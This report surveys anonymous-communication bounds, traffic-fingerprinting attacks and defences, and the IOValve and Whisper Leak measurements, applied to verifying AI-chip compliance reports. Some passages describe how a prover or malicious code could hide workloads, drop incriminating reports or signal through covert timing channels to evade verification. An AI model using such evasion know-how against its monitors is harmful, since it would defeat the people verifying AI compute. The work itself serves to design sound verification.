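*On the Complexity of Anonymous Communication Through Public Networks* (Ando, Lysyanskaya and Upfal, 2020) proves a lower bound on how many messages participants must send to resist such an attacker if the network must also keep working when messages get lost. The average number per participant has to grow faster than the logarithm of the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the encryption keys in bits. For a 128-bit key the base-2 logarithm is 7, but the theorem gives a growth rate rather than an exact number of messages.

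Ando and colleagues assume that every participant sends one message of fixed length, as chips on a schedule would. They also assume that each message goes to a different recipient, but chips would all send their reports to the verifier. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to chips, but the deletion attack does if the verifier can tell which report is missing.

### The anonymity trilemma

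In 2018 Debajyoti Das and colleagues proved that an anonymous network cannot combine strong anonymity, low delay and little dummy traffic. Purdue University's web page on the work, *Anonymity Trilemma*, summarises the result as a choice of two out of these three properties.

The proof considers an observer who controls the receiving end, watches the lines of two suspects, A and B, and wants to know which of them sent a particular message. For compliance reports, this observer would be a verifier that had tapped the lines of two sites. The network delivers every message within a known time, so the observer knows the message entered during a window of *w* rounds. If B sent nothing in that window, the observer can conclude that A sent the message.

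In one version of the model, the *n* users coordinate. Exactly one real message enters the network in each round, and each user sends one real message every *n* rounds. In each round, each user also has a probability β of sending a dummy. Let δ be the probability that B was silent, which would make the observer certain. Kuhn, Kitzing and Strufe (2020), in *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication*, who checked and tightened the original results, give the bound

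δ ≥ 1 − [(*w* − 1) + β*nw*] / (*n* − 1),

or zero if the fraction is greater than one. The *w* − 1 in the fraction reflects B's chance of having sent a real message during the window, and β*nw* reflects its chance of having sent a dummy.

Take 100 sites, a window of ten rounds and no dummies. Then δ is at least 1 − 9/99, or 0.91, so the observer can usually name the sender. Setting δ to zero and solving for β*n*, the number of dummies per real report, gives

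β*n* = *n*/*w* − 1.

With a window of ten rounds, that is nine dummies for every real report.

In the other version, users do not coordinate. Each sends something, real or dummy, with probability *p* in each round, so

δ ≥ (1 − *p*)<sup>*w*</sup>.

This can reach zero only if *p* is 1. The table shows the minimum number of dummies per real report for 100 sites. The last column allows a one-in-a-million chance that the observer becomes certain, and assumes that each site has a real report in 1% of rounds.

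| Window (rounds) | Coordinated sites | Uncoordinated sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 9 | 74 |
| 50 | 1 | 23 |
| 100 | 0 | 12 |

Coordination saves so much because the sites can ensure that each sends exactly once per window, which amounts to a fixed schedule. With a ten-round window, a site with something to report might wait nearly ten rounds for its turn, and then up to ten more for delivery.

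These are minimum requirements, and meeting them doesn't guarantee anonymity. They rise if the observer secretly controls some of the mixes. If the observer controls *c* mixes and *c* is less than *w*, the general form of the trilemma rules out strong anonymity when 2β(*w* − *c*) is noticeably below 1. If *c* is at least *w* and the delay has a fixed limit, no amount of dummy traffic is enough.

The result covers networks that pass messages from relay to relay. Kuhn and colleagues point out that it does not cover DC-nets, another of Chaum's inventions, in which everyone transmits in every round and only the combination of all the transmissions reveals the message. A DC-net avoids the delay but needs a transmission from every participant for each message. Das, Meiser and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma*, extended the analysis to users who coordinate in such ways. They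 found that coordination can provide better anonymity than the 2018 result predicts, though they warn in the subtitle that it "is not enough".

The Purdue page calls the pattern of real messages a "fourth factor". If a million messages arrive within a millisecond, a network can hide each one by delaying it a millisecond. If only a few arrive each second, even a one-second delay gives little protection.

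Piotrowska's simulations show the same effect. In a network where each message passed through three mixes, and each mix held it for a random time averaging a tenth of a second, adding users increased anonymity and reduced the need for dummies. Mixes that waited for batches of 1,000 messages gained no anonymity from extra users and were slow when traffic was light. Piotrowska works for Nym Technologies, which builds a network of the kind that did well, but the theory predicts the same pattern.

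### The counting bound

The trilemma concerns the link between a report and its sender. A prover might also want to hide how many reports each site sends, since a site with many fault reports probably has many chips. Gelernter and Herzberg proved in 2013 that this stronger goal requires a minimum overhead, which Kuhn and colleagues call the "counting bound".

Suppose the verifier has received ten real reports, and an observer has seen site B send only nine messages. The observer then knows that B did not send all ten reports. To prevent this, every site must have sent at least as many messages, real or dummy, as the total number of real reports the verifier has received. With *h* honest sites, that requires at least *h* − 1 dummies for each real report. For 100 honest sites, that is at least 99 dummies per real report, and a longer delay does not reduce the number.

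Kuhn and colleagues showed that the trilemma applies even to networks that only try to hide who sent which message, because the attack behind it already succeeds against them. Das and colleagues had presented it as a limit on networks that hide everything about the sender. Kuhn and colleagues also converted the bounds to the same units and found that the trilemma requires more traffic than the bound from Ando and colleagues, and that the counting bound requires the most. Ando and colleagues had ranked their own bound above the trilemma because it involves an active attacker.

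They also argue that all these bounds are stricter than many users need, because the bounds require each sender to hide among all the others. A smaller group may be enough in practice. A designer could also have every participant send a fixed number of messages in each round. An observer counting messages would then learn only that no participant had sent more real messages than that number.

### Do the bounds apply to AI chips?

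Suppose a treaty publishes a list of declared chips, and each chip owes one report an hour. Every chip then has a real message to send in every round, so *p* is 1 and the trilemma's bound on δ is zero, even with a window of a single round. The chips need no dummies, because their real reports hide one another. The one-message-per-round assumption behind the coordinated bound does not hold here. Kuhn and colleagues similarly find that the attacks behind both the trilemma and Ando and colleagues' bound fail against threshold mixes if each user sends one message and each mix waits for all of them. The remaining drawback is the wait for the slowest chip.

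The counting bound would still require far too much traffic. If 100,000 chips deliver 100,000 reports an hour, each chip would have to send 100,000 messages an hour, ten billion in total, so that any one of them could have sent all the reports. Hiding how many reports each chip sends gains nothing, because everyone already knows that each sends exactly one an hour.

Even a mix with little overhead may not be worth adding, because a fixed schedule already prevents an outside observer from learning anything about the workload. A mix would add protection only against the verifier, and only if nothing in the reports identified the chip. An ordinary signature would identify it, so the chips would need a group signature, which proves that some chip on the list signed without revealing which one. Each chip would also have to report only the past hour's operations instead of a running total, because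 the verifier could match one hour's total to the last.

Even then, 24,000 busy chips would show up as 24,000 busy reports. The mix would hide where the training run was, but not its size or start time. The verifier could still add up the chip-hours for compute accounting, but it could no longer challenge the chip that sent a suspicious report. Checks on a chip's location would have to bypass the mix, since they depend on how quickly an identified chip replies.

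The prover could run the mix itself, because it already knows where its jobs are, but it might drop incriminating reports. Serjantov and colleagues warn that letting a mix hold messages back helps it resist attack but also helps a dishonest mix manipulate the flow. With a pool mix, the verifier could not tell whether the prover had dropped a missing report or was still holding it in the pool. A timed mix that must deliver exactly 100,000 valid reports every hour gives the prover far less room to cheat.

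Message overhead rises again when reports are rare. Suppose the 100,000 chips send only fault reports, 50 a day in total, and the prover wants to hide which chip had each fault. If it accepts a window of one hour, every chip has to send at least one message an hour. That makes 2.4 million messages a day, or about 48,000 for each real report. If each chip instead decided at random every minute whether to send a dummy, reducing the observer's chance of certainty to one in a million would take about 30 million messages a day.

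But an hourly reporting schedule produces that many messages anyway. Reserving space for rare events in the routine reports therefore hides them with the least overhead, if the verifier can wait up to an hour to learn of them.

Hiding a whole site takes much more dummy traffic. Kuhn and colleagues mention an even stronger goal than those behind the bounds, hiding that someone takes part in the network at all. A mix cannot do this, because an observer can see the site's traffic going into it. If a state wanted to conceal which five of 50 buildings contained AI chips, the other 45 would have to send identical traffic, so there would be nine decoys for every real site. The decoys would also need to pass other checks, such as a comparison of electricity use. If the state never declares a site to the verifier, the chips there send no reports, so there is no traffic to disguise.

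## Experiments on web traffic and on devices that report events

Experiments measure how much an observer can learn from the traffic of real software, while the proofs show what a defence can hide if its assumptions hold. Most experiments concern website fingerprinting, in which an observer guesses which web page someone is loading from the size, timing and direction of encrypted packets. A smaller body of work covers wildlife sensors, smart light bulbs and other devices that transmit only when something happens, which resemble a monitored chip more closely.

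In a typical fingerprinting experiment, researchers load each page many times and record the traffic. They use some of the recordings to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, and the rest to test it. Most tests are "closed-world", meaning the visitor loads only pages from a list the attacker knows. With 100 equally popular pages on the list, a blind guess is right 1% of the time.

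### Padding packets without hiding the total

*Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (Dyer, Coull and colleagues, 2012) tested nine defences against seven classifiers. Some defences added random padding to each packet, others rounded its length up, and one padded every packet to the maximum of about 1,500 bytes. The most elaborate, traffic morphing, made one page's packet lengths resemble another's. The defences increased the data sent by between 3% and 86%.

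None of the defences worked. Even against the most effective one, the best classifier identified the correct page out of 128 82% of the time, after training on only 16 recordings of each page.

The defences failed because they left the total amount of data largely exposed. A large page needs more packets than a small one, whatever size the packets are. A classifier given only the total bytes sent in each direction was right 41% of the time. Earlier researchers had reported that padding every packet to the maximum cut an attack's accuracy from 98% to 7%, but that attack relied on packet lengths, the only feature the padding removed.

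Dyer and colleagues then tried a deliberately wasteful defence called BuFLO (Buffered Fixed-Length Obfuscation). It combines a fixed schedule, padding and dummy packets, and keeps the stream going for a minimum time. A typical setting is one 1,500-byte packet every 20 milliseconds for at least ten seconds, which makes all pages that load within ten seconds look alike. For a slower page, the stream stops when the page has loaded, so the stream's duration reveals roughly how large the page is.

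When the duration and total size leaked in this way, attackers still identified 27% of visits. Hiding them better reduced that to 5%, but the visitor had to send and receive more than five times as much data as without the defence.

### Tamaraw and the ideal attacker

*A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues, 2014) found that BuFLO wasted bandwidth on hiding the number of packets the visitor sent and did too little to hide the number received. The paper's replacement, Tamaraw, uses a separate fixed rate for each direction. After the page has loaded, it adds dummy packets until the total reaches the next multiple of a set number, so an observer can learn only the page's approximate size.

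They also changed the test, because a defence that beats every existing attack may still fail against a new one. They assumed an ideal attacker, who can tell two websites apart unless the sites produce exactly the same traffic. No real attacker can do better. The table shows the ideal attacker's success on a list of 800 websites.

| Defence | Ideal attacker's success | Extra bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
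| Tor's own defences in 2014 | 77.5% | 25% |
| BuFLO | 41.5% | 199% |
| Tamaraw, cheaper setting | 3.4% | 199% |
| Tamaraw, stronger setting | 0.4% | 687% |

(Tor is a network that hides who is visiting which website by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers.)

If all 800 sites are equally popular, a success rate of 3.4% would be expected if they produced about 27 different traces. The traffic would then reveal at most log<sub>2</sub> 27, or 4.8 bits, by the same counting argument that applies to padded message lengths. At the stronger setting, there would be about three traces, which reveal at most 1.6 bits.

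Cai and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the bandwidth that any defence needs for a given level of security. The lower-overhead version of Tamaraw used 31 times the minimum overhead and BuFLO used 1,965 times, so a much more efficient defence might exist.

### The defeat of adaptive padding

Sending traffic at a fixed rate makes web pages slow to load. Marc Juarez and colleagues tested BuFLO and the defenses based on it in *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015), and found that they increased loading times by 145% to 200%. Few people would accept that delay on Tor, which is already slow.

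An alternative, WTF-PAD, never delays a real packet. After each packet, the sender starts a timer with a random length drawn from a distribution of typical gaps between packets. If the timer runs out before the next real packet, the sender transmits a dummy packet and may send more to imitate a burst. The dummies fill unusually long gaps, which would otherwise help an observer identify the web page.

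Juarez and colleagues recorded 40 visits to each of 100 popular home pages. The leading attack at the time used a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which compares a new recording with the most similar old ones. It identified 17% of protected visits, against 87% of unprotected single-page visits in a related test. The defence increased bandwidth use by 54% without increasing loading time.

*Deep Fingerprinting* (2018) reported an attack that uses a convolutional neural network, a type of model then common in image recognition. The network's input is only the direction of each packet, not its size or exact time. The training data came from 95 sites with 1,000 visits each. The attack identified the correct site 98.3% of the time when the traffic had no defence, and 90.7% of the time when it was trained on traffic protected by WTF-PAD.

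The table compares the two sets of tests. In each case, the accuracy is that of the best attack tried.

| Defence | Accuracy in *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (100 sites) | Extra bandwidth | Extra delay | Accuracy in *Deep Fingerprinting* (95 sites) | Extra bandwidth | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BuFLO | 19% | 348% | 145% | 13.5% | 246% | 137% |
| Tamaraw | 19% | 38% | 200% | 16.8% | 328% | 242% |
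| WTF-PAD | 26% | 54% | 0% | 90.7% | 64% | 0% |

The 2018 tests also included the older nearest-neighbours attack, which scored 16.0% against WTF-PAD, almost the same as in the original study. Repeating the old test would therefore not have revealed a problem. The information had been in the traffic all along, but the old classifier could not use it.

*Deep Fingerprinting* suggests that its attack worked against WTF-PAD because a convolutional network can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs in a recording, and adaptive padding disrupts some patterns at random but leaves others intact. The larger number of recordings probably helped too, since another older attack did much better against WTF-PAD than it had against a similar defence in an earlier study.

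The two fixed-rate defences held up better because they remove the traffic patterns instead of disturbing them. Even so, an accuracy of 13.5% is about 13 times that of a blind guess, because the observer can still see roughly how long a page took to load. The overheads of these defences are also hard to estimate. Tamaraw used 38% extra bandwidth in one study and 328% in the other, and the difference is partly due to the dummy traffic it sends after the page has loaded.

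Closed-world tests overstate the attacker's success, because real people also visit sites outside the attacker's list. *Deep Fingerprinting* therefore added 20,000 other sites to the test, and the attacker had to pick out visits to the 95 sites of interest. When WTF-PAD was used as the defense, the attacker found 68% of those visits, and 96% of the visits it flagged were to sites of interest.

### Newer defences and the 2026 HTTP/2 tests

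Researchers have since proposed dozens of attacks and defences. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*, sort the defences into four groups: adaptive padding, morphing, traffic regularisation (fixed rates and methods derived from them), and adversarial perturbation, which adds dummy traffic chosen to fool a classifier. They conclude that many defences still fail against an attacker who trains on protected traffic. One recent attack, WFCAT, makes detailed use of packet timing and identified over 59% of visits protected by Surakav, a defence that had been much more effective against two earlier attacks.

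Attackers used to need new recordings every couple of weeks because websites change. Cui and colleagues describe a newer attack that, after an update with a small number of new examples, was 92.4% accurate on traffic recorded 56 days after its training data.

Palette, a regularisation method, sorts websites into groups with similar traffic and shapes the traffic of every site in a group towards a common profile. This reduces the overhead, but the groups have to match the sites' current traffic, so they go out of date as the sites change.

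Tor packs its traffic into units of equal size, so most of these studies ignore packet length. Cebere, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary encrypted web traffic, where packet lengths vary, in *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting*. They saved copies of 100 pages from each of five websites (Amazon, BBC, Reddit, Udemy and Wikipedia) and replayed each page 500 times under each defence. They then tuned five attacks separately for each combination of website and defence.

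The attacks were scored with F1, which accounts for both missed pages and false identifications. With 100 pages, blind guessing scores about 0.01 and a perfect attack scores 1. Without a defence, several attacks scored at least 0.9 on every website.

The strongest defence that a visitor could use alone was a version of Tamaraw. It cut the best attack's score to 0.24 on Amazon and the BBC, 0.38 on Reddit and 0.42 on Wikipedia, but only to 0.88 on Udemy. The median page took twice as long to load, with 4.7 times the download and 7.7 times the upload. A browser can slow its requests and add dummy ones, but the operating system decides how to divide the data into packets and when to send them, so the stream did not have a truly fixed rate.

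Websites can also apply the defence on their own servers, but a page usually comes from several. A BBC page in the tests used about eight. Cebere and colleagues estimated how many of the 100 pages remained plausible after an attacker had seen the traffic. When only one server protected its connection, the answer for the BBC was 2.3 at best. When every server used Tamaraw, it was 63. On Udemy, protecting every server left 97.5 plausible pages out of 100. (These estimates may be too favourable, because the methods behind them can miss some leakage.)

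The study also shows how much a result can depend on the effort put into the attack. FRONT, a defence that sends dummies at random times, at first seemed to work very well on Wikipedia, where the best attack scored 0.065 with 100 recordings of each page. The best score rose to 0.43 in the main test, which used 500 recordings of each page and attacks tuned to the website.

### Sensors that report rare events

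A web page produces a dense stream of packets, and an observer can learn private information from their pattern. A monitoring device usually has nothing to report, so the mere fact that it sent a message may be revealing. Sensor network researchers often use the example of a panda reserve, where sensors send a radio message when they detect a panda. A poacher who can see which sensor transmitted first knows where to hunt.

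In 2007 Kiran Mehta, Donggang Liu and Matthew Wright proposed periodic collection, a defence that uses a fixed schedule with dummy packets. Every sensor in a panda reserve sends one encrypted packet per period, using a dummy when it has nothing to report, so a poacher with receivers across the whole reserve sees the same traffic whether or not there are pandas.

The drawback is delay, which grows with each hop a report makes from sensor to sensor on its way to the base station. Each sensor holds the report until its own next slot. If no queues form, a report that makes *h* hops with a period of *T* takes *hT*/2 on average and at most *hT*. With ten hops and a ten-second period, the average would be 50 seconds and the maximum 100. A report from a chip with a direct line to the verifier would wait only once, for half a reporting interval on average.

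The same researchers proposed a less demanding method, source simulation, in which sensors transmit as if imaginary pandas were wandering through the reserve, giving the poacher several trails to follow. This works only if the imaginary pandas move like real ones. Web defences that imitate other traffic have the same weakness.

In 2008, Min Shao and colleagues proposed a scheme called FitProbRate to reduce the delay. Each sensor sends dummies at random intervals that follow an exponential distribution, which describes the gaps between events that are equally likely to happen at any moment. When a real event occurs, the sensor sends its report as soon as it can without making its recent intervals fail a statistical test for that distribution, rather than waiting for the next dummy. It then adjusts later intervals to bring the average back to normal.

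To illustrate the benefit, suppose a chip sends one message an hour on average and an alarm arises at a random moment. The figures below were calculated for this example and don't come from the sensor studies.

| Rule for sending the alarm | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Next message on a fixed hourly schedule | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Next message on a random schedule | 60 minutes | no limit; over three hours in 5% of cases |
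| Earliest time that passes the test (FitProbRate) | often close to zero | depends on recent intervals and the test |

A random schedule delays alarms more than a fixed one because an alarm is more likely to arise during a long interval than a short one. When alarms are rare, FitProbRate shortens the delay by more than the random schedule lengthens it. Even if the chip has just sent a dummy, it can often send the alarm almost at once, because about 1.7% of intervals on such a schedule are shorter than a minute anyway.

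But passing one statistical test is a weaker guarantee than sending the same traffic whatever happens. Basel Alomair and colleagues later pointed out that real events tend to produce a short interval followed by a longer one, because the sensor then delays to restore its average interval. An observer who looks at pairs of intervals can find this pattern even when a test of single intervals misses it. WTF-PAD failed in much the same way, when a new classifier detected structure that earlier ones had missed.

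Chips add another problem, because many may need to report at once. At one message per chip per hour, the example facility's 100,000 chips send about 1,667 messages a minute, give or take about 41 from random variation. An alarm from one chip would go unnoticed in this traffic, and alarms from a single 72-chip rack probably would too. But if a forbidden training run set off alarms on 24,000 chips within a minute, the total would jump more than tenfold, even though each chip's intervals could still look normal. A fixed schedule with a shorter interval avoids both problems but requires more messages.

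### Smart homes

An attacker can tell what a smart-home device is doing from only a few encrypted packets. *WiFinger* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who listens to a home's encrypted Wi-Fi, perhaps from outside the building. When someone turns on a Philips Hue light bulb, the router sends it a 254-byte packet, the bulb answers with 333 bytes a fraction of a second later, and the router then sends another 129 bytes. When someone turns the bulb off, the first two packets are each one byte longer, which is enough for the attacker to distinguish off from on.

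The listener's equipment misses 15% to 20% of the packets or more, and unrelated traffic gets mixed in. Older methods that look for an exact sequence of packets therefore work badly. WiFinger looks for traces of the sequence instead, and a few dozen examples of each event are enough to train it. In tests on 31 kinds of event, it detected 85% of events on average with almost no false alarms, while two earlier methods detected 49% and 46%.

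This is also evidence that traffic analysis could work against compliance reports on real, noisy networks. A method designed for noisy traffic worked despite the noise, although the older methods failed.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (Baena, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found 531 papers on detecting devices and events, but only 38 on preventing detection. The defences in the 38 mostly pad packets, inject dummy traffic, or shape the traffic by changing its timing.

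*Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller designed to use extra bandwidth only where it helps. It divides traffic into ten-second windows. At the end of each window, it estimates which of packet size, timing, bursts and direction would most help identify the device. For the next window, it chooses from 17 combinations of padding, splitting, short delays and dummy traffic, or leaves the traffic unchanged. The operator sets limits on the extra bandwidth and delay.

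On three public collections of device traffic, the standard setting added 5% to 7% to the bandwidth and less than a millisecond of delay. It reduced attackers' F1 scores by 13% to 23%, and a setting with a larger budget reduced them by 28% to 44%. These attackers had been trained only on unprotected traffic. When Worae and colleagues retrained them on protected traffic, the attackers regained much of their lost scores on two of the three collections.

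The controller would work poorly for compliance alarms. It chooses its protection based on the previous ten seconds of traffic, so an alarm after a long quiet spell would go out under the settings for quiet traffic. It was also designed to hide which device is present, but a treaty's list of declared chips would already reveal that, and an observer would want to know what the chips are doing.

### From pages and light bulbs to chips

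Web defences have to disguise traffic that their designers do not control. Pages range from a few kilobytes to many megabytes, their owners change them without warning, and readers want them quickly. The designers of a compliance report can choose its length and timing in advance, and a routine report can wait for its slot, so they can meet the conditions for zero leakage far more easily than a web browser can. The main remaining leak in BuFLO and Tamaraw also disappears, because a chip that reports for as long as it exists never reveals when a job has finished loading or running.

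For the same reasons, the web overheads are a poor guide to how much overhead compliance reporting would need. Tamaraw's 199% overhead comes from making small pages look like larger ones, whereas a chip that always sends the same few hundred bytes has no differences in size to hide.

In other respects the observer of a data centre has an easier task. A web attacker has to pick one page out of hundreds or thousands after seeing a few seconds of traffic. An observer of AI chips may only need to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a large training run is under way, and can watch for months. Small differences then add up, as they do with missed slots. A classifier might tell a busy chip from an idle one with 51% accuracy from an hour of traffic. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over about 6,800 hours (nine months) of traffic from one chip would be right 95% of the time.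 One hour of traffic from 24,000 chips on the same job would be more than enough to reach that accuracy.

The observer could also collect good data for training a classifier. Website attackers record their own visits to the pages on their list. Similarly, a state that operates the same chips and monitoring devices under the same treaty could run its own AI training jobs, record the reports, and train the classifier on them.

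The BBC tests point to the further risk that a facility could send its compliance reports on a perfect schedule and still reveal its workload through a second, unprotected connection. For example, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence might send error reports from the same machines, and the security processors might download updates only when idle. The schedule has to cover everything the monitoring system sends, and ordinary business traffic needs its own protection if it reveals the same facts.

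These results also suggest that, before a treaty relies on a reporting system, testers should record the final hardware both busy and idle, train the newest classifiers on that traffic, and combine observations from many chips over a long period. Any classifier that does reliably better than chance reveals a leak, but if none does, the system may still leak to a classifier that nobody has built yet, as WTF-PAD did for three years. To trust the system, the parties would also need a design in which the workload cannot affect when a message leaves or how long it is.

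## Measurements on AI hardware and AI services

Two recent projects measured these defences on AI systems. Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025), in *IOValve*, put a separate processor between an AI server and the network so that everything the server sends leaves in equal blocks at equal intervals. They measured how much this slows the server. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, used encrypted traffic to infer what people were asking commercial chatbots, then tested three lighter countermeasures.

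### How IOValve works

IOValve is for companies that rent whole servers in a public cloud to train or run models on confidential data. These companies do not trust the software on the servers, because it includes drivers, libraries and frameworks from many suppliers, any of which could contain malicious code. Even if the system blocks unauthorised connections, such code could speed up or slow down the permitted traffic in a pattern that an accomplice at a network switch could decode. Security researchers call this a covert channel. It is deliberate, unlike the leaks that traffic analysis exploits, and it is harder to stop.

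The defence runs on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card that is a small computer in its own right, with its own processor and memory. The prototype uses Nvidia's BlueField-3. The DPU is the server's only link to the outside, and data crosses it in three stages:

1. The DPU regularly checks a queue in the server's memory and copies any waiting data into its own memory.
2. At fixed intervals, it encrypts one block of preset size and sends it to the DPU of another server. If no data is waiting, or the other DPU has no room, it sends a dummy block, which the receiver discards.
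3. The receiving DPU copies the real data into its own server's memory.

The default block is 256 KiB. The system pads smaller messages and splits larger ones. Each pair of servers has one permanent connection in each direction, however many the software requests, because opening and closing connections could also carry a signal.

The DPU fetches data at its own pace, so the server cannot flood it with packets. Lee and colleagues rejected a separate box further along the cable partly because it would have to process whatever the server sent, and the resulting congestion could reopen a covert channel. The same concern would apply to a treaty device that sits on the cable and sends reports on its traffic.

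The data owner still has to trust the DPU, the cloud company's hardware and the physical security of its buildings. Lee and colleagues argue that a large cloud company would not risk its business by attacking its customers, so they defend against rogue employees and outside hackers who attack through software. They exclude hardware attacks, even one as simple as plugging in a second network card.

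### Can the workload disturb the timing?

The Pacer team could not rule out that contention on a server's internal connections delayed its packets. Lee and colleagues tested this by saturating one server's memory while another machine timed 1,000 small messages to it. The average round trip rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds with an ordinary network card, which reads from the server's memory, and from 7.04 to 7.09 with the DPU using its own memory. Flooding the internal connection between server and card increased the delay by 20% for the ordinary card and 0.85% for the DPU.

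They compared the delays with and without interference using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of measurements have the same distribution and 1 when the sets do not overlap. For the ordinary card, the statistic was 1 in the memory test and 0.997 in the connection test. For the DPU, it was 0.069 and 0.09.

The last two values are small, but they may reflect a real difference. With 1,000 independent measurements in each set, chance alone would produce a statistic above 0.061 only about one time in twenty. Conditions may have drifted slightly between runs, or the traffic may leak a little information about the workload, which an observer might detect by timing many thousands of packets. The test left out the sending schedule because its delays would have masked the effect. Lee and colleagues did not train a classifier on the complete system's traffic, so the claim that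 an observer learns nothing is supported mainly by the system's design.

### The cost in speed and bandwidth

Lee and colleagues compared IOValve with Nvidia's standard communications software on two servers. Each server had one Nvidia P40 processor, and a single 100-gigabit-per-second cable connected them.

| Test | Effect of IOValve |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) | 2.1% to 4.1% more time |
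| Batch inference with Llama 3 8B, at the fastest batch size (20 prompts) | 1.4% fewer tokens per second |
| Batch inference, across batches of 1 to 50 prompts | 0.2% to 8.5% fewer tokens per second |
| Training a model for molecular simulation | 3.4% more time |
| Fine-tuning a model for molecular simulation | 5.1% more time |
| Network throughput alone | 16.8% to 39.1% lower |
| Network delay alone | from 77.4% to 2.8 times higher |

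(Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Batch inference means running a model on many prompts at once.)

The network slows down much more than the jobs do. The delay rises because IOValve copies data three times, while the standard software copies it once. Small messages are affected most, since a 64-byte message travels in a block 4,096 times its size. When the servers exchanged less than 2 megabytes at a time, the throughput gap between IOValve and the standard software reached about sixfold. Using 64 KiB blocks reduced that gap. Mixing block sizes would also reduce the waste, but the choice of size would leak information, and Lee and colleagues leave open how much leakage would be tolerable.

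They report neither the interval between blocks nor the amount of dummy traffic, so IOValve's bandwidth overhead is unknown. The overhead is limited by the cable, which can carry at most one block every 21 microseconds. If the blocks filled half the cable's capacity, each server would send 540 terabytes a day, whether busy or idle. Inside one building this may cost little, because the owner has already paid for the cable. Over a long-distance line it would be too expensive for most users.

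### Why regular traffic is cheap to shape

When several chips train one model, each does part of the arithmetic and then they exchange results. Nvidia's communications library handles the exchange with a few standard operations. One of them, AllReduce, adds up every chip's results and gives each chip the total. The same exchanges recur throughout the job, with almost the same amount of data each time. The software can fill most blocks with real data, so it needs little padding.

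The jobs also spend much of their time computing, when a slower network does not delay them. If a job spends a tenth of its time waiting for the network and IOValve reduces throughput by a quarter, the waits become a third longer and the whole job takes about 3% longer. In the fine-tuning tests, the overhead fell as Lee and colleagues increased the size of the model or the number of training examples, because the chips then did more computing between exchanges.

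By the same reasoning, a job that waits for the network 40% of the time would take 13% longer. The P40 dates from 2016, and a modern chip would finish its share of the arithmetic much sooner. The fine-tuning method compresses the model and trains only a small set of added parameters, so the servers probably exchanged less data than in a full training run. Modern clusters also have faster networks, so their overhead is hard to predict.

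Each DPU serves its partners in turn, so each connection gets less bandwidth as the number of partners grows. A run on 24,000 chips, at eight to a server, involves 3,000 servers. If every server had a connection to every other, a 100-gigabit link would give each connection about 33 megabits per second, or one block every 63 milliseconds. The owner could raise this rate by listing only the partners that the job needs, but an observer could then see which servers work together. A device that sends compliance reports avoids this trade-off because it needs only one partner, the verifier.

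*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies fixed-rate traffic to the verification of AI clusters. A prover that controls all outgoing packets could send a hidden message by varying how many leave in each 10-millisecond window. On a 100-gigabit line with 200-byte packets, the count can take about 625,000 values, enough for 19 bits per window, or about 20 megabytes a day. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. The paper proposes fixing both the order and the number of packets per connection. This leaves the opening and closing of connections as the main signal, which IOValve's permanent connections would remove.

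IOValve is poorly suited to chatbots, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. People want answers quickly, and because the lengths of questions and answers are unpredictable, a block large enough to hide them would waste a lot of bandwidth.

### What Whisper Leak could infer

A chatbot usually streams its answer, sending each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model produces it. An eavesdropper can see the sizes of the packets and the pauses between them, but cannot read the tokens.

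McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether this series reveals the topic. They asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 phrasings and repeating each one 100 times. They mixed these queries with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random spaces to make every query unique, so that a provider could not answer from a stored copy. They then trained three types of classifier and tested them on 20 phrasings not used in training.

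McDonald and Bar Or scored the attacks by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the attacker flags. A perfect attack scores 100%, and they put blind guessing at 50%.

The best attack scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score was 71%. (The paper's text reports 17 models above 98%, but its detailed results show only 13.) Packet sizes usually revealed the most. On Mistral Large, an attack using only sizes scored 100%, while one using only timing scored 64%.

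Because a real eavesdropper would be looking for something much rarer, McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall, meaning the attacker would catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That projection is based on small tests. The published figures imply that each test contained about 2,300 unrelated conversations, and one false alarm among them would cut the projected precision at 20% recall from 100% to under 5%. The tests show that topics leak, but they are too small to show that an eavesdropper could search a whole country's traffic without false alarms. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same work, also warns that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

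### Random padding, batching and dummy packets

The table shows how each countermeasure affected the attack on GPT-4o mini. McDonald and Bar Or chose this model for their summary because it was highly vulnerable and the countermeasures helped it relatively little.

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding: text of random length added to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat larger messages |
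| Batching: five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Packet injection: dummy packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Researchers tested random padding on live traffic from Microsoft's servers and simulated batching and packet injection on recordings from OpenAI's. Results for other models varied widely. Batches of five removed most of the risk for most models in the simulation. Packet injection cut the score of an attack based on packet sizes from 90% to 72% on Grok 3 mini, but did not help Gemini 1.5 Flash.

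Several providers already sent tokens in groups, probably to reduce the number of messages or screen updates, but this did not fully protect them. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 tokens at a time, yet the best attack still scored 84%. An attack using timing alone scored 83%, so hiding the sizes completely would have made little difference.

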